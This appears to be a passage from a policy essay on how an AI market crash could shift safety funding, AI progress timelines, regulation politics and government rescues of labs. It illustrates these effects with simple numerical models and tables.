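Coefficient Giving can act very quickly. It approved a $10 million grant for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. It would have less money in a crash, as it did in 2022, but it also advises dozens of other donors, some with billions of dollars to give. Those without large AI holdings would be especially useful then.

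The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two before awarding grants. It distributed about $34 million in 2025, so it could rescue a few groups but couldn't replace Coefficient Giving. Its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, was also an early investor in Anthropic, so a crash could reduce this money too.

Smaller funds are better suited to supporting individual researchers. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists one that gives grants of $5,000 to $200,000, though a reorganisation may delay its payments. It also lists a training organisation that began making fast grants in 2026. Replacing the $250 million lost in the example above would take 1,250 grants of $200,000. EA Funds, a charity that pools donations, is building a larger programme with a full-time team, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

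Governments would probably respond more slowly than donors, because they usually set budgets a year or more ahead. The UK AI Security Institute could hire some researchers who lost their grants, but a recession would also strain its budget. Donors could probably rescue a handful of important groups within two months, as some did after FTX collapsed. Replacing several hundred million dollars a year would probably take at least a year, and longer if most of the remaining donors also held AI shares.

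## Whether slower progress would make up for smaller safety budgets

A funding shock would probably give safety researchers more time but less money. The net effect on safety depends on how much safety work people finish before AI models acquire a capability that would be dangerous without better safety methods, such as the ability to run large cyberattacks without human help.

### Multiplying time by effort

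The simplest model is:

safety work done in time = effort per year × years until the dangerous capability arrives

Suppose the capability is three years away and safety researchers do 100 units of work a year, or 300 units before it arrives. A shock slows progress so that it takes 4.5 years instead, but also cuts safety work to 60 units a year, so the total falls to 270. If safety work had fallen only to 80 units a year, the total would have risen to 360.

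The shock increases total safety work if the extra time more than offsets the cut in yearly safety effort. With 50% more time, a 40% cut in yearly effort reduces the total by 10% (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9), while a 20% cut still leaves the total 20% higher (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). The total shrinks only if yearly effort falls by more than a third.

The earlier estimate was that a shock in 2027 would delay progress by roughly 3 to 10 months. For a milestone otherwise three years away, that delay would make up for a cut in safety effort of only 8% to 22%, although more distant milestones would be delayed longer.

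Safety budgets may also fall before progress slows, because data centres already under construction keep opening. If the slowdown in the example starts after a year, only the last two years of work take longer, and the capability arrives after four years instead of 4.5. Safety effort then totals 320 units at 80 a year, or 240 at 60 a year. If the capability was originally only a year away, it arrives no later than it would have without the shock, so any cut to safety work reduces the total done before then.

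Safety budgets have also been growing quickly, so a shock could do harm just by stopping that growth. Suppose safety effort would have doubled every year, from 100 to 200 to 400, for a total of 700 over three years. If it stays at 100 for 4.5 years instead, the total is 450, even though no safety group has cut its budget.

### What the simple model leaves out

A 40% cut in safety spending may reduce useful work by less than 40%. If funders support the most promising projects first, the projects they drop are worth less than average. Suppose useful work rises with the square root of effort. A 40% cut in effort then reduces useful work by about 23%, and 50% more time would outweigh that loss (1.5 × 0.77 = 1.16 times the original total). But labs would probably cut research on distant dangers first. If that research is the most valuable, a 40% cut could remove more than 40% of the value.

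Some safety research is also more useful when done on stronger models. A team studying how models deceive their overseers needs models that can deceive well. Suppose a year of work in the last stage before the dangerous capability does twice as much good as an earlier year. Without a shock, effort is 100 a year, so two early years and one late year total 100 × (2 + 2) = 400. The table shows what happens if a shock adds 1.5 years and cuts effort to 60 a year.

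| When the additional time comes | Early years | Late years | Value of safety work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All early | 3.5 | 1.0 | 330 |
| Spread evenly | 3.0 | 1.5 | 360 |
| All late | 2.0 | 2.5 | 420 |

Only the late delay beats 400. This is one advantage of a shock that leaves data centres unbuilt, since it slows progress mainly after a year or more. But AI models now do some safety research, so slower progress would also give safety researchers weaker assistants.

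Staff losses can outlast the cut that caused them. Suppose safety effort falls from 100 to 60 a year for 18 months, and then the budget fully recovers. If the staff return too, the total over 4.5 years is 60 × 1.5 + 100 × 3 = 390. If many have found other careers and effort recovers only to 70, the total is 300, the same as without the shock. But a crash would also leave many capability researchers looking for work, and some could move into safety if anyone could afford to hire them.

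Making laws and building institutions takes time much more than money. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it, and a bigger budget probably wouldn't have sped up the negotiations much. For this kind of work, an extra year could be worth even a large budget cut. But lawmakers would have to use that year for AI safety, and a crash would give them other problems to deal with. Ramzanali (2026) warns in *After the AI Crash* that when Congress responds to a crisis in a hurry, it tends to shelve reforms that take time to work out.

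### How a rebound could use up the time gained

Progress might also run faster than normal after a slump and make up for the delay. Suppose the dangerous capability is three years away at normal speed, and a shock halves the speed of progress for two years. By the end of the slump, models have made one year's worth of normal progress and have two years' worth left. Safety effort is 60 a year during the slump and 100 afterwards.

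| Speed of progress after the slump | Years until the capability | Safety work done |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal | 4.0 | 320 |
| 1.5 times normal | 3.3 | 253 |
| Twice normal | 3.0 | 220 |

If the rebound is strong, the capability still arrives on its original date, but safety researchers have done 80 fewer units of work. The rebound also shortens the last stage, when safety work may be most valuable. At twice the normal speed, the final year's worth of progress takes six months.

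The main reason to expect a rebound is that a crash would leave behind cheap computing power. Vladimir Nesov, a reader of *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025), pointed out in a discussion with its author that labs can cut their spending on training at short notice, while cloud companies need years of use to pay off a data centre. A crash would therefore mostly hurt the cloud companies, and cheaper computing might leave the labs about as well off as before.

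Remmelt called this a solid point and found it worrying. Computing could stay cheap for at least the three years or so that the chips last. Researchers who no longer had to rush out products might use that computing to explore new designs that need less data and computing power. If they found one, progress could overtake the old trend.

Nobody has measured how strong such a rebound would be, but there are reasons to expect a limited one. To progress faster than normal afterwards, labs need something they saved up during the slump, such as idle chips or methods they couldn't afford to test at full scale. If investors stop construction for two years, labs won't have the data centres that would have been built in that time, so progress will probably resume at about its old speed but from a lower level, and most of the delay will last. The rebound should be strongest after a short slump in which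 construction carried on, but such a slump doesn't gain much time.

### Whether a crash would make regulation easier

Remmelt mainly sees a crash as a political opportunity, because executives short of money would be too distracted to fight off restrictions, journalists would turn against them, and the public would be angry about the waste. In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter suggested using a lull in tech lobbying to lock in international treaties and controls on large models. Another idea there was to require developers to get approval before selling a model and have independent auditors check their safety tests.

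Some people in Washington are already preparing for a crash. Ramzanali, a technology policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, wants Congress to debate reforms beforehand so that they are ready when it comes. Hendrix (2026) introduced Ramzanali's view of a crash as a "significant policy opportunity" in the interview *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for structural reforms at a Vanderbilt event in April (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event*, 2026).

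But most of Ramzanali's eight proposals concern finance, jobs and market power. One, a new AI regulator, might also take on safety. Two others could make the rebound stronger. Public bodies would buy stranded data centres cheaply and turn them into a public cloud, and the government would pay for AI research that companies had dropped. Both could help university safety researchers, but they could also help people working on capabilities.

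Knight Lee, a reader of Remmelt's post, doubted that a crash would change much politically. Lee expected richer companies to buy the failed labs, people to keep using AI, and only investors to be outraged. Remmelt replied that artists, privacy advocates, environmentalists and others were already angry, and that a crash would bring their complaints together. But Remmelt accepted that a crash wouldn't stop AI companies by itself. Remmelt thinks campaigners would also need a broad coalition, which the AI safety community is too insular to build.

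Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects a crash to make good regulation harder. In *Bubble Politics*, an essay published after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, he argues that AI experts earned their credibility by correctly predicting that AI would progress faster than most people expected. Politicians would see a crash as proof that the experts were wrong. He thinks policies against catastrophic risks would suffer badly, because they depend on people taking very fast progress seriously and neither party reliably supports them. Populists could then dismiss the experts and campaign against AI in general.

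Leicht also expects the leading labs to keep advancing, since they have already secured most of their computing for the next few years. In the model above, that would be a poor outcome, because safety work would have hardly any extra time, less money and politicians who have stopped listening. Leicht accepts that a small crash could be useful if it separated AI policy from product launches, because some of the most serious risks come from models that labs use internally and haven't released.

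Remmelt also expects people to ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash. The two disagree about whether anger over jobs, art and wasted money could still produce rules that reduce catastrophic risk. Some rules could address that anger and also reduce the risk. If developers were liable for the damage their models cause, they would have a reason to test for dangerous behaviour, whatever voters thought about the future of AI. A ban on using copyrighted text would do much less for safety, except by making training more expensive.

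Leicht's warning probably has less force now than in 2025, because politicians can judge AI by what it has already done, including the past year's incidents and cancelled releases, and rely less on forecasts. The sell-off in late 2026 was a small test. Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5% between October 6 and November 20, and the Nasdaq index fell by 17.9% (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Much of the political argument that followed was about bailouts. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asked Democrats to rule out public money for the industry in advance. But share prices fell while AI companies were still raising and spending huge sums, so the sell-off can't show how politicians would react if a large lab collapsed.

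### Labs that gamble to survive

A lab close to bankruptcy may take risks that a healthy lab would avoid. Suppose a lab owes $50 billion. If it tests its next model properly, the company will be worth $45 billion. The lenders will get all of it and the shareholders nothing. If it skips the tests and launches early, there's a 30% chance that the company will be worth $80 billion and a 70% chance that it will be worth $10 billion. The company's average value falls to $31 billion, but the shareholders have a 30% chance of getting $30 billion.

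Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Many insolvent American savings banks did it in the 1980s by making riskier loans. They could do so because the government insured their deposits, which gave depositors little reason to withdraw their money.

Lenders can limit the gamble by setting conditions or forcing a sale. A lab that is nearly out of money also has less computing power to build something dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have far too much cash to be in this position soon. A weaker lab could be, and it wouldn't need the world's best model to do harm, because matching a capability costs much less than reaching it first. If slower progress at the frontier gave safety researchers an extra year, a desperate lab could use up some of that time by releasing a dangerous model a few months after the leaders had reached the same level and held their own models back for testing.

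Labs may also take more risks before a crash if they expect the government to bail them out. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report by the Open Markets Institute, makes this argument against bailouts in general. The institute notes that in November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure, then withdrew the idea after a public outcry.

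### What a government rescue would do

Karthik Tadepalli gave another reason to doubt that a crash would slow AI much, arguing in a comment on Remmelt's post that the American government would support AI companies because it is competing with China. Remmelt disagreed but said that growing military contracts, or funding on the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act for the semiconductor industry, could be a reason to reconsider.

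The government has become much more willing to intervene in companies since then, but it hasn't spent nearly as much. It has announced 49 investments worth $30.8 billion since January 2025 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*). That is about 11% of the CHIPS Act figure, spread across many industries. In June, President Trump considered public stakes in AI labs, though there was no legal way to arrange them (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). The following month, Sam Altman reportedly proposed that leading AI companies give the government 5% of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Owning those shares would give the government a financial reason to keep their prices up.

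The government can also help a company without spending anything. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November 2026, Trump and other officials lobbied the board to bring him back, which it did after 11 days. Osmonbekov reports that Trump assured the board that the administration wouldn't punish Nvidia for possible breaches of export controls or securities laws. *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30% on the day Huang returned.

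*'Too Big to Fail'?* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that critics saw this as the AI industry's first bailout. Nvidia received no public money, so the word is a stretch, but the legal scholar Cheryl Block, whose work the Open Markets Institute uses, counts relief from legal obligations as a covert bailout. For an AI lab, that could mean relief from safety rules. Such relief would be the cheapest rescue for the government but the worst for safety, because it would speed up releases and weaken testing.

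A government rescue would also shorten the delay, and it might not help safety budgets much. When the American government saved the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80% of the company, so existing shareholders lost most of their stake. If the government rescued a lab on similar terms, the lab could keep buying chips while safety donors who held its shares had far less to give. A military rescue would probably also favour speed and secrecy over outside testing.

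The government could instead make safety a condition of its help. For example, it could require a lab to spend a fixed share of its computing power on safety or to let outside researchers test its models. Ramzanali opposes bailouts but thinks any financial relief should come with matching public benefits, such as a public stake. A rescue with conditions like these could improve safety, but a government hurrying to save a failing company may not insist on them.

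### One failure, a general slump or slower growth

Whether the extra time would make up for the lost safety funding depends on the kind of shock. The table applies the model to invented but plausible figures and assumes the dangerous capability is three years away. It leaves out rebounds, rescues and new laws.

| Shock | Years until the capability | Safety effort per year | Safety work done |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
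| None | 3.0 | 100 | 300 |
| One leading lab fails | 3.3 | 87.5 | 292 |
| Investment falls at every lab | 3.7 to 5.0 | 70 | 259 to 350 |
| Revenue growth slows | 3.2 | 85 | 268 |

If one leading lab fails, its rivals will keep advancing AI, so the table's assumed slowdown is only 10%. The other assumptions are that the lab did a quarter of all safety work and that other employers take on half of its safety staff. The slowdown and the loss of safety work then nearly cancel out. The result depends mostly on which lab fails. If it were Anthropic, the loss of safety work would probably outweigh the time gained, because many safety donors' wealth and pledges are in Anthropic shares. If it were a lab with only a handful of safety staff, very little safety work would be lost.

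A fall in investment at every lab is the only one of these shocks likely to gain much time. The range in the table assumes that safety effort falls by 30%, and that progress continues normally for a year and then slows by 26% to 50%, as in the earlier estimates for halved growth in computing power. The extra time probably outweighs the lost effort, because the least promising safety projects would tend to be cut first. If useful safety work rises with the square root of effort, the shock leads to more useful work across the whole range.

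That conclusion depends on the dangerous capability being at least three years away and on the slump lasting long enough to delay it. If the capability were two years away, progress would slow only in the second year, and safety researchers would do between 165 and 210 units of work instead of 200. A quick rebound or a government rescue would also weaken the conclusion. Ramzanali distinguishes a crash confined to the AI industry from one that spreads to the whole economy, as in 2008. An economy-wide crash would slow AI for longer, but it would also strain the public budgets that fund government safety institutes.

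If revenue growth only slows, safety work will probably shrink by more than progress does. In the table, progress slows by only 5%, because labs with big reserves can keep up their research. Safety effort falls by 15%, because donors lose wealth and labs favour work with quick returns. The size of that fall depends on how far AI shares drop and how much cash donors have set aside. Analysts disagreed about how far shares would drop even during the November sell-off, when Capital Economics thought they had further to fall and Goldman Sachs stuck to its forecast (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic’s record IPO*).
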